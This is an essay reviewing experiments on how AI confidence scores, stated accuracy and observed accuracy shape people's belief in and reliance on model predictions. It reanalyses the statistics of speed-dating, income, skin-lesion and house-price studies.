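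Clinicians in that study were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the system was confident (7.82 versus 7.69, p = .039). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar link between an AI's certainty and people's confidence in their own decisions. A displayed score may therefore affect how sure people feel even when it doesn't change their trust in the system.

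### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A model's prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts a customer's health insurance costs. Two people of the same age, with the same habits and medical history, may still have very different costs, and records of more such people would not remove that variation. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The prediction may also be uncertain because the training data contained few people like this customer. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. An ordinary confidence score doesn't show which kind is involved.

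*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) used this insurance task to compare the two in an experiment with 240 people. People who saw either kind of uncertainty relied less on the predictions than people who saw no uncertainty information, and randomness in the data had the larger effect. One possible reason is that people who hear that costs are inherently unpredictable see little point in consulting any model, even though random variation sounds less like a fault of the model than a gap in its knowledge does.

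*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the two kinds in two experiments on house prices, each with 80 people, so the difference behind that explanation may not be real. Participants estimated a price, saw the AI's price range and then revised their estimate. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the range. Someone who starts at $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and ends at $250,000 scores 0.5 for moving halfway.

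In the first experiment, the AI's ranges varied from 3% to 90% either side of its estimate. One group was told that the width came from variation in the data, the other that it came from the AI's limited knowledge. People moved less towards the AI's estimate when its range was wide. If anything, the decline was steeper for limited knowledge (p = .08), the opposite of the result in the insurance task. In the second experiment, half of the participants saw a separate level for each kind of uncertainty. On average, people moved 88% of the way to the AI's estimate when both levels were very low and 18% when both were very high. When both were very high, at least half of the responses ignored the advice completely.

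The two teams agree that people rely less on a prediction as its uncertainty grows, but disagree about whether the source of that uncertainty matters. Holstein and colleagues made participants pass a comprehension test on the two concepts before starting, so confusion about them probably doesn't explain the null result. But the first experiment had 40 people per group, so it could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

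### "72%" or "51 out of 72"

Zhang and colleagues expressed scores as "N times out of 10" because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. They did not test the same scores as percentages. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, made a comparison of this kind with 50 people, none of them trained in skin cancer diagnosis. Each judged 15 photographs of skin lesions as cancer or benign, saw an AI's answer and gave a final one, with no feedback. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Participants saw one of four displays:

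| Display | Example | Did switching rise with the AI's confidence? | Switches to a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | – | No (p = .62) | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | 82 | No (p = .97) | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | 72 | No (p = .80) | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | Of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign | Yes (p < .001) | 12 of 21 |

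Only people who saw the frequency display switched more often when the AI was more confident. They didn't think they understood the AI's confidence any better than people who saw percentages did. When they and the AI had picked the same wrong answer, their confidence in that answer fell by 2.5 points on average, whereas the confidence of people who saw no scores rose by 13.3 points.

The frequency display differs from the percentages in its numbers as well as its wording. The first number is the calibrated score, and the second is roughly that score multiplied by itself, since 72% of 72 is about 51. The second number therefore varies more, rising from 36 to about 90 as the score rises from 60% to 95%. Participants may have responded to these larger differences, or to a small second number such as 51 out of 100, rather than to the frequency format itself. Testing a display of "72 times out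 of 100" would separate these explanations. Each display also had only about a dozen users, who all judged the same 15 photographs, so a few unusual people or images could have strongly influenced the results.

No display significantly reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted. But each group had around 20 such disagreements, so a test could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was about 30 percentage points or more.

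Across all four groups, people switched to the AI's answer in 46 of the 86 disagreements in which the AI was wrong and in 154 of the 289 in which it was right, a rate of 53% in both cases. Participants as a whole could not tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. The formula for the income experiment then predicts their final accuracy almost exactly. They started at 53% and the AI was at 80%, so the formula gives 53 + 0.53 × 27, or about 67%, which matches their actual result. The scores could not have helped them avoid every mistake, since two of the AI's three wrong answers had raw scores of 82% and 94%.

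### Do low scores count for more than high ones?

High scores changed behaviour in the income experiment, whereas the significant changes among the breast clinicians came from low scores. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier report by the insurance researchers, also with 240 people, found that trust fell when uncertainty was high and rose when it was low, compared with predictions shown alone.

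The results differ partly because what counts as a low score varied between studies. A score of 85% was low for the breast clinicians' system, but in the income task, scores in that range made people switch more often. Like the students with the phone, people may have compared the score with what they expected of the system. The people predicting incomes had seen the model get about three in four cases right, so 85% may have seemed high to them.

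Having to choose between two answers may also give high scores more influence than low ones. In the income task, a calibrated score of 60% still means that the model's answer is more likely to be right than the alternative, unless the user knows something that the model doesn't. Users therefore have little reason to keep their own answer when the score is low, but a strong reason to switch when it is 95%. Clinicians who rate their trust don't have to choose between answers, so they can lower the rating when a score looks poor.

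The breast cancer study does not establish that low scores affect trust more than high scores do, even among its own participants. Rezaeian and colleagues point to a "potential asymmetry" because the drop in trust was significant and the rise was not, but this does not show that the drop was larger than the rise. The two changes differ in size by 0.06 points, with a margin of error, estimated from the p-values, of at least 0.2 points either way. A general decline in trust of 0.03 points after the first set of suggestions, for example from tiredness, would be enough to produce the whole difference.

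The gap in trust of about 0.27 points between high and low scores is more certain, because it doesn't depend on the set without scores. Twenty-eight people were enough to detect that gap. If low scores do move trust by 0.06 points more than high ones, a similar experiment would need at least 650 clinicians to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

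## What happened when accuracy figures were shown beside the score

Accuracy figures influence people even when a system displays no confidence score. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this in three experiments with nearly 3,800 workers on Mechanical Turk. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates and could change each answer after seeing a model's prediction. After 20 cases they learned how many the model got right, then did 20 more.

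In the first experiment, people were told that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or were told nothing about it. Everyone saw the same answers from the model, which got 16 of the first 20 right. People switched to its answer more often when the stated accuracy was high, but this effect shrank once they saw a summary of the results on those 20 cases. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switch rates before the summary and 1.4% after it. In the second experiment, one model got only 11 of the first 20 right. After that summary, people who had read "90%" no longer switched detectably more often than people who had read "60%" (p = .515). The third experiment varied the observed accuracy, and people switched more often after a better result whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

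Rechkemmer and Yin kept this task and added a confidence score to every prediction.

### The same predictions with different scores

The study randomly assigned 1,224 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, to eight groups of 138 to 163 people. The groups covered every combination of three factors: scores that were all low (0.5 to 0.8) or all high (0.8 to 1), a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% on the first 20 cases. In each case, participants saw the score and the stated accuracy beside the model's answer. After giving their final answer, they entered the probability that the model was right. After the first 20 cases, a summary showed participants the model's accuracy and their own. The model's observed accuracy then stayed on the screen beside the other two figures for the remaining 20 cases.

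Rechkemmer and Yin paired the same predictions with different confidence scores, all produced by real models. They trained four models of different types, some of which tend to produce higher scores than others, and picked cases where the models gave the same answer with different scores. For one couple, two models might both predict "yes", one with a score of 0.65 and the other with 0.92.

Over the first 20 cases, two of the models gave identical answers and got 11 right. The other two also matched each other and got 19 right. The two pairs therefore disagreed on at least eight cases, so the researchers analysed the results for each pair separately. Over the last 20 cases, all four models gave the same answers and got 16 right, so the researchers could compare all eight groups directly.

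Two groups used each model. The instructions told one group that the model's accuracy was 60% and the other that it was 90%, and the groups differed in no other way. Both figures can be true of the same model if they were measured on different test data.

A drawback of this design is that the low scores in the last 20 cases were on average too low and the high ones too high, since the models were right 80% of the time. The scores also differed between models in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Over all 40 cases, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.64 for the neural network but only 0.18 to 0.28 for the other three models.

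### What moved, and by how much

The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, taken from the Rechkemmer and Yin supplement. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero. Most intervals extend about 0.16 on either side of the estimate in the first phase and about 0.12 in the second.

| Comparison | Belief | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First 20 cases, model right on 11** | | | | |
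| High or low scores | 0.72* | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Stated accuracy 90% or 60% | 0.26* | 0.17* | 0.17* | 0.37* |
| **First 20 cases, model right on 19** | | | | |
| High or low scores | 0.47* | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Stated accuracy 90% or 60% | 0.29* | 0.15 | 0.30* | 0.21* |
| **Last 20 cases, all groups** | | | | |
| High or low scores | 0.56* | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy 90% or 60% | 0.27* | 0.15* | 0.19* | 0.10 |
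| Observed accuracy 95% or 55% | 0.45* | 0.35* | 0.75* | 0.77* |

In the first phase, high scores clearly raised belief but did not change self-reported trust. Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that stated accuracy tended to have a larger and more reliable effect than the score on whether people followed the model. The agreement rates hardly support this, since the two effects of the score average 0.14 and the two effects of stated accuracy average 0.16. Neither half of the experiment alone could rule out a zero effect of the score on agreement, but the halves involved different people, and combining them gives an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.25. High scores therefore probably made people agree with the model slightly more often.

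The evidence that stated accuracy mattered more comes from the switch rate where the model was right on 19 cases (0.30 against 0.06) and from self-reported trust. Participants gave both trust ratings at the end, so they rated the first phase from memory, after seeing the summary and working through 20 more cases. This may have blurred any effect of the score, but it did not hide the effect of stated accuracy, which participants also had to recall.

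The second phase gave much clearer results. High scores still raised belief but had no detectable effect on agreement, switching or self-reported trust. The intervals rule out effects above 0.17 on agreement and 0.15 on switching. Observed accuracy had the largest effect on all three measures. Its effect was about four times that of stated accuracy on switching and about eight times on self-reported trust.

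Part of this may be because the summary also showed participants their own accuracy. Their first answers were right only 53.6% of the time in the first phase, so a typical participant learned that the model was either about as good as they were or some 40 points better. In an exploratory analysis of their earlier data, Yin and colleagues found that people seemed to make this comparison, and mostly followed the model more when it had outperformed them. The 0.75 may therefore include the effect of being outperformed as well as the effect of seeing an accuracy figure.

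### Belief in single predictions

The ranking was reversed for belief, where high scores had a larger effect than stated accuracy in both halves of the first phase. When the halves are combined, the difference is well beyond chance. In the second phase, the score again had a clearly larger effect than stated accuracy (0.56 against 0.27). Its effect was also larger than that of observed accuracy (0.45), but that difference could be due to chance.

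The confidence score outweighed the accuracy figures on one of the four measures, belief, at least until people had a result from their own cases. Later summaries can omit this, as when Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that the level of confidence had "minimal impact on trust", although Rechkemmer and Yin count belief as a form of trust.

The confidence scores had a modest effect on belief. When the model was right on 11 cases, participants shown high scores rated its answers 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct than those shown low scores did. If the scores averaged near the middle of their ranges, the high and low scores were about 25 points apart, so belief moved by less than a third of that gap. Participants did not simply copy the score, but Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that it served as an anchor because both the score and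 the participants' estimates ran from 0 to 1.

Cohen's d also exaggerates the contrast between belief and behaviour in the first phase, because switch rates varied far more from person to person than average beliefs did. The 7.2-point difference in belief gave a d of 0.72, which implies a standard deviation of 10 points. Stated accuracy raised switch rates by 5.5 points, but this gave a d of only 0.17, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points. With that standard deviation, the score's effect of 0.15 on switching is about 5 points. High scores may therefore have raised the switch rate by almost as many percentage points as they raised belief, and the effect would still be hard to distinguish from noise.

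Even so, the score had little effect in the second phase. If the spread was similar there, an effect of 0.04 amounts to about one point of switching, compared with 24 points for observed accuracy.

### Two favourable figures together

Rechkemmer and Yin found that high confidence scores raised belief more when the stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. The difference between the two effects was 0.32 standard deviations when the model was right on 11 cases, 0.38 when it was right on 19, and 0.23 in the second phase. When the model was right on 11 cases, high scores added roughly 5 or 6 points to belief at a stated accuracy of 60% and about 9 points at 90%.

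The first interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.64), and the third barely excludes it. The researchers also tested 24 interactions, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. But this interaction appeared in two separate sets of people and again when they moved on to new cases, which would rarely happen by chance.

It also partly shows how users respond to a "yes" with 90% confidence from a model with a stated accuracy of 60%. The score raised their belief, but by less than it would have if the stated accuracy had been higher. This caution was reasonable, because all the scores they saw were above 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 60%.

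Stated and observed accuracy combined in a similar way, but on different measures. In the second phase, a high stated accuracy made people switch more and report more trust only if the observed accuracy was also high. Yin and colleagues had found much the same when no scores were shown. The score and observed accuracy did not interact detectably on any measure, so these results don't show that any unfavourable figure weakens the others. When stating their beliefs, people who had just learned that their model was right on 11 of 20 cases gave its high scores about as much weight as people whose model had been right on 19.

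A newer experiment by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, offers some support for the link between scores and stated accuracy. In it, 373 people judged whether ten short accounts, for example of a car accident or an operation, were true. A fictitious lie detector, described as either 54% or 89% accurate, gave its verdict on a slider from −50 (lie) to 50 (truth), with positions further from zero meaning more confidence. Participants answered on the same scale. Their answers were closer to the verdicts of the more accurate detector, but the difference was significant only when the verdict was very confident. Participants were apparently especially suspicious of strong confidence from the less accurate detector.

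Loconte and colleagues also report that people's ratings differed more from the detector's as its confidence rose, mainly when it called an account a lie. This seems to contradict the effect of scores on belief, but the measure makes it hard to tell. Someone who always moves the slider half as far as the detector does would end up 5 points from a verdict of 10 and 20 points from a verdict of 40, despite following both equally. A general reluctance to call people liars would also widen the gap on lie verdicts. The participants didn't ignore the accurate detector. With its help, they had a 76% chance of rating a random true account as more truthful than a random lie, compared with 57% with the poor detector's help. The accurate detector alone would have achieved 90%.

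That experiment also shows that an accuracy figure can go unnoticed. Of the 427 people who had passed an earlier attention check, 52 could not pick the detector's accuracy from six options at the end, and the researchers excluded them.

### What 20 cases reveal about a model

The figure that moved behaviour most came from only 20 cases. A standard way to express the uncertainty in such a result is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, describes in a guide for people who test detectors. If a model gets $s$ of $n$ cases right, the lower limit $p_L$ is the accuracy at which a result at least that good would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit $p_U$ is the accuracy at which a result no better than that would occur only 2.5% of the time:

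$$\sum_{k=s}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{s}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

For 19 correct out of 20, the second equation reduces to $1-p_U^{20}=0.025$, which gives an upper limit of 99.9%. The other limits need a computer.

| Correct out of 20 | Observed accuracy | 95% interval for long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| 16 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
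| 19 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |

A model that gets 11 of 20 predictions right could, over many more predictions, turn out to be right less than half the time or three-quarters of the time. Rechkemmer and Yin therefore describe people's heavy reliance on observed accuracy as potentially irrational, and Yin and colleagues warn that people may come to distrust a good model after a poor start.

In the last 20 cases of the experiment, everyone saw the same answers from the model, 80% of them correct, while participants' own first answers were right 62.8% of the time. People who had seen the model get only 11 of the first 20 cases right switched to its answer much less often than people who had seen it get 19 right. If they were as likely to switch when the model was right as when it was wrong, a 24-point gap in the switch rate would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 percentage points (0.24 ×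 the 17-point difference between the model's accuracy and their own). They could not have known this. The intervals around the accuracy figures assume that the cases are a random sample, but the researchers had picked the first 20 to produce exactly 11 or 19 correct answers.

But 20 cases are enough to show that a model's stated accuracy is far from its accuracy on the cases at hand. If a model is right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets 11 of 20 random cases (55%) or fewer right is about 6 in 100,000. If it is right 60% of the time, the chance that it gets 19 or more right is about 5 in 10,000. About half of the participants were in a group with one of these combinations, so they had good reason to doubt that the stated accuracy applied to their cases. It was sensible for them to prefer the observed figure, as long as they didn't treat it as exact.

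The same reasoning fits what Yin and colleagues found when no confidence scores were shown. Stated accuracy kept some influence after 16 correct answers out of 20, a result that is plausible for accuracies of 60%, 70% and 90%. The difference between a stated 60% and 90% stopped mattering after only 11 correct answers, which made 90% implausible. However, stated accuracy still mattered in their third experiment, where the lower figure was 50%, so participants were not following the statistics closely.

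### Low stakes, lay users and extreme figures

Rechkemmer and Yin call their study exploratory and ask for confirmation in other settings. Their participants had little money at stake. They received $1.50, plus $1 if their final answer to one randomly chosen case was correct, so raising the chance of a correct answer on a single case from 50% to 80% added less than a cent to their expected pay. In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues offered some people ten cents for every correct answer and found no detectable difference in how often they followed the model. That suggests small payments have little effect on reliance, but both teams decline to extend their results to decisions with serious consequences, such as a medical prognosis.

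The participants were also lay people who did barely better than chance at the task in the first phase. People with little insight into a case have little to weigh against the model's answer, whereas an expert might use the score to decide when to overrule it. Rechkemmer and Yin add that data scientists, who know more about uncertainty, might respond differently, as might users who see confidence expressed in words such as "likely correct".

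The researchers chose extreme levels to get clear effects, and the size of an effect depends on how far apart the levels are. The observed accuracies differed by 40 points, the stated accuracies by 30 and the average scores by perhaps 25. Dividing each effect by its gap does not change the ranking in the second phase. For every ten points, switching rose by 0.19 standard deviations with observed accuracy and by less than 0.02 with the score. Belief rose by 0.11 with observed accuracy and by 0.22 with the score.

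This adjustment assumes that effects grow in proportion to the gap, which may not be true. An accuracy figure of 55% or 95% is almost enough to decide whether to follow a model, at least for someone who is right about half the time. Rechkemmer and Yin note that they do not know what effect the confidence score would have after an intermediate figure such as 80%, when the decision is less obvious and information about the particular case might be more useful.

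## Does a score count for more when nothing else is shown?

Rechkemmer and Yin found that high confidence scores hardly changed how often people followed their model, although earlier papers had linked confidence to trust. They suggest that people relied on the accuracy figures and almost ignored the score. They add that the earlier papers could have found a link because a score's value "may have greater influence on people's trust" in the model's predictions when it is the only performance indicator shown.

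They proposed this after seeing their results. Their experiment could not test it because all eight groups saw the model's stated accuracy beside every prediction, so no group saw the score alone.

Yin and colleagues had used the same speed-dating task in 2019 without scores, so the two studies together cover three of the four possible combinations before participants learned the model's results:

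| | No accuracy figure | Stated accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No score** | One group in 2019 | The other groups in 2019 |
| **Score shown** | No group in either study | All eight groups in 2022 |

The conjecture doesn't specify which measure of trust it concerns. In the 2022 experiment, high scores raised belief even when shown beside accuracy figures. Testing a group shown only the score would therefore be most informative about agreement, switching and self-reported trust, on which the score had little or no detectable effect.

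### What people in the earlier studies could see

The conjecture can explain the discrepancy only if people in the earlier studies had little besides the score to go by. Rechkemmer and Yin cite four papers at this point: Antifakos and colleagues on memory aids, Lim and Dey on location and sound applications, Verame and colleagues on handwriting, and Zhang and colleagues on income.

| System | How it displayed confidence | What else people could use to judge it |
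|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | Low, medium or high quality, constant for 30 trials and explained as an average number of correct items | Their own memory of the numbers |
| Location and sound applications | Certainty, along with information about how the application worked | What the application did, which was not always appropriate |
| Handwriting reader | One of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", for each page | A running count of correct submissions, and the original page |
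| Income model | "Correct N times out of 10" for each case | The model's accuracy on the last ten practice cases, and the result of every case |

The income study is the clearest problem for the conjecture. Its participants learned far more about the model's accuracy than Rechkemmer and Yin's did. They saw the correct answer after each of 20 practice cases, heard how many of the last ten the model had got right, and then got feedback on all 40 test cases. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants received a single summary halfway through. The people predicting incomes still switched much more often when the score was high, which suggests that information about accuracy isn't enough to make people ignore a score.

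A narrower version of the conjecture could still be true, in which an accuracy figure weakens a score's effect only when people see both numbers as they decide. Zhang and colleagues announced the model's accuracy once, before the test cases, whereas Rechkemmer and Yin displayed it beside every prediction.

The handwriting study does not settle this question. It kept a count of correct submissions on the screen throughout, but the count was a poor guide to the AI's accuracy because participants may have corrected the pages they reviewed. Only pages accepted unchecked gave direct evidence of the AI's accuracy, and the 60 participants accepted just 126 of those, about two each.

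The memory aid had no separate accuracy figure, but its quality label served as one, so the students' success with it cannot show what happens when people see a score without one. The study also measured performance, not trust. Rechkemmer and Yin may have meant to cite the 2005 phone experiment, which they mention elsewhere as evidence about trust. It fits the conjecture better because the bar was the only figure shown. But after each video, the students saw a message stating which ringing mode the phone had chosen, so they could also judge its choices directly.

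A score shown alone doesn't always change behaviour either. Participants in the skin-lesion experiment by Cao and colleagues got no feedback, so they had no observed accuracy to rely on. Those who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage did not switch more often as it rose. With only about a dozen people per display, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a score without a track record will influence users.

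The conjecture could still be right about the effect of a score shown alone. But it does not explain why the income study and the speed-dating study got different results, because participants in both studies knew how accurate the model had been.

### How one figure could take weight from another

One way to make the conjecture precise is to treat belief as a weighted average. Suppose a user combines a prior opinion $x$, the confidence score $s$, the stated accuracy $a$ and the observed accuracy $o$:

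$$b=\frac{w_x x+w_s s+w_a a+w_o o}{w_x+w_s+w_a+w_o}.$$

If the score rises by $\Delta s$ and nothing else changes, belief rises by $\Delta s$ times the score's share of the total weight. Adding another figure with a positive weight reduces that share. The table shows the effect of raising the score from 0.65 to 0.90.

| What the user combines | Weights | Score's share | Rise in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
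| Prior opinion and score | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| The same, plus stated accuracy | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0.083 |
| The same, plus observed accuracy | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1/6 | 0.042 |

The score's effect on belief did not clearly shrink when Rechkemmer and Yin's participants learned the observed accuracy, though with these weights it should have halved. In the first phase, the effect was 0.72 standard deviations among people whose model was right on 11 of the 20 cases and 0.47 among people whose model was right on 19, or about 0.60 on average. In the second phase, it was 0.56 across all groups (95% interval 0.44 to 0.67). Half of the first-phase average would be 0.30, well below that interval.

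Equal and triple weights are only an illustration, but the published results allow a rough estimate of the real ones. Among people whose model was right on 11 of the first 20 cases, belief rose by 7.2 points when the score was about 25 points higher, so the score's share was about 0.29. It rose by 2.7 points when stated accuracy was 30 points higher, a share of 0.09. In the second phase, observed accuracy moved belief about half as much per point as the score did.

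If the score's share is 0.29 and observed accuracy has half the score's weight, adding observed accuracy should reduce the 7.2-point effect to about 6.3 points. This experiment would struggle to detect such a small drop, so the results are consistent with mild dilution. By the same calculation, removing stated accuracy would raise the effect only to about 7.9 points, so on this model a score shown alone would influence belief more, but by too little to matter much.

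A fixed-weight average also wrongly implies that a high score adds the same amount to belief whatever the accuracy figure is. In the experiment, high scores raised belief more beside a stated accuracy of 90% than beside 60%. The better accuracy figure seems to have made people take the score more seriously. People who see no accuracy figure presumably assume some level of accuracy. If they assume one between 60% and 90%, a score shown alone should move their belief more than a score beside "60%" does, and less than a score beside "90%". The conjecture would then hold for models with poor accuracy figures but not for models with good ones.

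Dilution should also work in the other direction, with accuracy figures counting for less beside a score, and there is some indirect support for this. When Yin and colleagues showed no scores, stated accuracy initially explained 6.1% of the variation in switch rates, about as much as two equal groups half a standard deviation apart would produce. When scores were shown, the corresponding effects in the first phase were smaller, at 0.17 and 0.30 standard deviations. But the studies used different models and participants, and the 2019 experiment included stated accuracies of up to 95%, so the scores may not have caused the difference.

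### A measured result or the model's opinion

Rechkemmer and Yin themselves suggest that people trust the confidence score less than accuracy because they see accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. This explanation has more to do with how people regard the two numbers than with how many are shown. They think the difference in trust could grow once people have seen the model's accuracy on real cases.

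The wording of their experiment encouraged people to see the numbers this way. Participants read that the researchers had evaluated the model on a large data set and found it correct for 60% or 90% of the people in it. For the confidence score, they read that "the model believes the chance for this prediction to be correct is" a certain percentage. These descriptions presented the accuracy figure as a measurement and the confidence score as the model's own estimate.

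Zhang and colleagues worded their score differently, telling participants that the model's prediction "is correct" so many times out of ten on similar people. This sounds like a record of past results, but the number came from the model's predicted probability. The label on the memory aid also sounded like a fact. Perhaps people in these two studies used the confidence figures because the figures sounded like measures of accuracy.

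Some people treat confidence as mere opinion even when they haven't been told the system's accuracy. Verame and colleagues did not tell participants how the handwriting reader calculated its confidence levels. Some participants saw no pattern in the levels, and one said the reader was only "saying its confidence, it's still not a 100% positive". Others thought pages with high levels were much more likely to be correct. The doubters mostly cited their experience with similar software, so removing an accuracy figure would probably not have changed their minds.

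The distinction between facts and estimates cannot explain all of Rechkemmer and Yin's results. If people had discounted the score because it was an estimate, it should have affected belief less than stated accuracy did, but it had a larger effect. The distinction also doesn't explain why observed accuracy affected switching so much more than stated accuracy, since both are measured results. People may have given the observed figure more weight because it came from cases they had worked on themselves, or because they saw it next to their own accuracy.

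Researchers could test the effect of wording without changing any numbers. One group would read that the model "believes" it has a 90% chance of being right, and another that it has been right on 90% of similar cases. If the second group followed high scores more often, even when both groups saw the same accuracy figure, wording would explain at least part of the gap between the studies. To avoid misleading participants, the researchers would need a model for which both sentences are true.

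### Belief can rise while the answer stays the same

Rechkemmer and Yin also suggest why scores changed belief but had little effect on behaviour. A user may adopt the model's answer only when their belief in it passes some threshold. With two possible answers and the same reward for either, a sensible threshold is 50%.

Suppose a user disagrees with the model on five cases and thinks its answers have a 20%, 30%, 35%, 60% and 70% chance of being right. The user switches to the model's answer when that chance is above 50%, which happens in two cases. If higher confidence scores raise each estimate by 7 points, the third rises only to 42%, so the switch rate stays at 40% even though the average estimate has risen. If the third estimate had started at 45%, it would have risen to 52%, and the switch rate would have risen to 60%.

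With over a thousand people and 20 cases per phase, some beliefs would probably start just below the 50% threshold, so a general rise in belief should produce at least some extra switching unless most beliefs are far from 50%. Most beliefs may have been far from 50% in the second phase, when people had just learned that the model was right 55% or 95% of the time and many had perhaps decided whether to follow it.

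A threshold alone can't explain why the score and observed accuracy had such different effects on switching. If a single threshold connects belief to choice, two cues that raise the same beliefs by the same amount should cause the same amount of switching. In the second phase, observed accuracy changed average belief no more than the score did (0.45 against 0.56), but it had a much larger effect on switching (0.75 against 0.04).

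One possible explanation is that a high score mainly reassures users who already agree with the model, while a good track record mainly persuades those who don't. Average belief covers all 20 cases, including those where the user agreed with the model from the start, but the switch rate covers only disagreements. Rechkemmer and Yin recorded belief for each case, so their data could be used to test this explanation, but the paper reports only averages over all cases.

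The order of the questions may also have mattered. Participants chose their final answer before they entered their belief that the model's prediction was right. The screen then reminded them that this was equivalent to believing their own answer was right, if they had agreed with the model, or wrong, if they had not. Someone who had rejected the model's answer would therefore contradict themselves by entering more than 0.5. The score could still influence how far below 0.5 they set their belief, but their answer was already final.

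This fits another of Rechkemmer and Yin's suggestions, that the score worked as an anchor. An anchor is a number that pulls a person's estimate towards it, whether or not they have good reason to rely on it. The score and the belief question both concerned the chance that one prediction was correct, and both used a scale from 0 to 1, whereas stated accuracy was a percentage that applied to the whole model. A participant who had just read "0.92" could easily use it as the starting point for their own estimate.

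Anchoring would also explain why scores did not affect self-reported trust. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 at the end of the session, when no score was on the screen. Rechkemmer and Yin point out that this rating is a broader judgement of the model, which may also reflect feelings such as surprise or confusion.

If the score affects belief mainly through anchoring, with users starting their estimates from the number they see, then the weights estimated earlier reflect that starting point more than trust in the model. Users who saw only the score might then show a strong effect on belief without following the model more often. To separate anchoring from persuasion, researchers could ask people to bet on each prediction or describe its chances in words. A high score should lead users to bet more if it persuaded them, but they would have less reason to if they had only anchored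 on it.

### What accuracy adds to a calibrated score

So far the question has been what people do with the two figures. What they should do depends on whether the scores are calibrated. If they are, and the user knows it, the model's overall accuracy tells the user nothing more about a single case. Calibration means that

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{score}=s)=s$$

for every score $s$ that the model gives. Averaging over all cases, the model's accuracy equals its average score. The accuracy figure is therefore a summary of the scores, and a user who knows the score for this case has no use for the average over other cases.

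Suppose two calibrated models, one with an overall accuracy of 60% and the other 85%, both predict "yes" for a couple with a score of 90%. The prediction has a 90% chance of being correct in both cases. The first model is less accurate overall because it gives low scores more often. So a user who follows the score and ignores the accuracy figure can be acting sensibly. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that case-specific confidence may be more helpful for trust calibration than a model-wide figure such as accuracy. Their experiment did not compare the two, because all participants learned about the model's accuracy.

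Accuracy is useful when the user doesn't know whether the scores are calibrated. If the model's average score is well above its accuracy on similar cases, the user should lower the scores, but can't tell from accuracy alone how much to lower any particular one.

Participants in the speed-dating study often had reason to do this. A calibrated model whose scores all lie between 0.8 and 1 must have an accuracy of at least 80%, and one whose scores all lie between 0.5 and 0.8 can be right at most 80% of the time. This makes it possible to check which of the eight groups saw figures that fit together:

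| Scores | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Do both accuracy figures fit the scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 55% | Yes |
| Low | 60% | 95% | No, observed accuracy is too high |
| Low | 90% | 55% | No, stated accuracy is too high |
| Low | 90% | 95% | No, both are too high |
| High | 60% | 55% | No, both are too low |
| High | 60% | 95% | No, stated accuracy is too low |
| High | 90% | 55% | No, observed accuracy is too low |
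| High | 90% | 95% | Yes |

In six of the eight groups, at least one accuracy figure did not fit the scores. The gaps were large, so different test data or a small sample probably did not cause them. In the income study, however, the scores were calibrated, and the average score and the model's accuracy on the test cases were both about 75%. People may therefore use a score less because an accuracy figure conflicts with it, not simply because one is shown.

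The speed-dating results give this idea only limited support. High scores raised belief more when the stated accuracy was high, as we would expect if people noticed the conflict between a high score and low stated accuracy. But the score's effect did not detectably depend on observed accuracy, for belief or any other measure. If people had been checking the score against the accuracy figures, the model's results on the cases they had just worked on should have been the most informative comparison.

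### One narrow range of scores per person

A simpler difference between the studies is the range of scores each participant saw. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant scores from 50% to 100%. Rechkemmer and Yin showed each participant either only low scores (0.5 to 0.8) or only high scores (0.8 to 1), and compared the two groups.

This matters if people judge a score by comparing it with the other scores they have seen. Suppose everyone switches in 40% of disagreements when the score is average for the model, and this rate rises or falls by one percentage point for each point the score is above or below that average. People who see scores from 55% to 95%, with an average of 75%, will switch in 20% of disagreements at the lowest score and 60% at the highest. If one group sees scores that average 65% and another sees scores that average 90%, both groups will switch in 40% of disagreements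 overall. Scores will then seem to have no effect when the groups are compared, although every person is responding strongly to them.

Rechkemmer and Yin's main analysis uses each person's average over 20 cases, so it would not reveal this kind of response, such as people shown high scores following the model more often at 0.98 than at 0.82.

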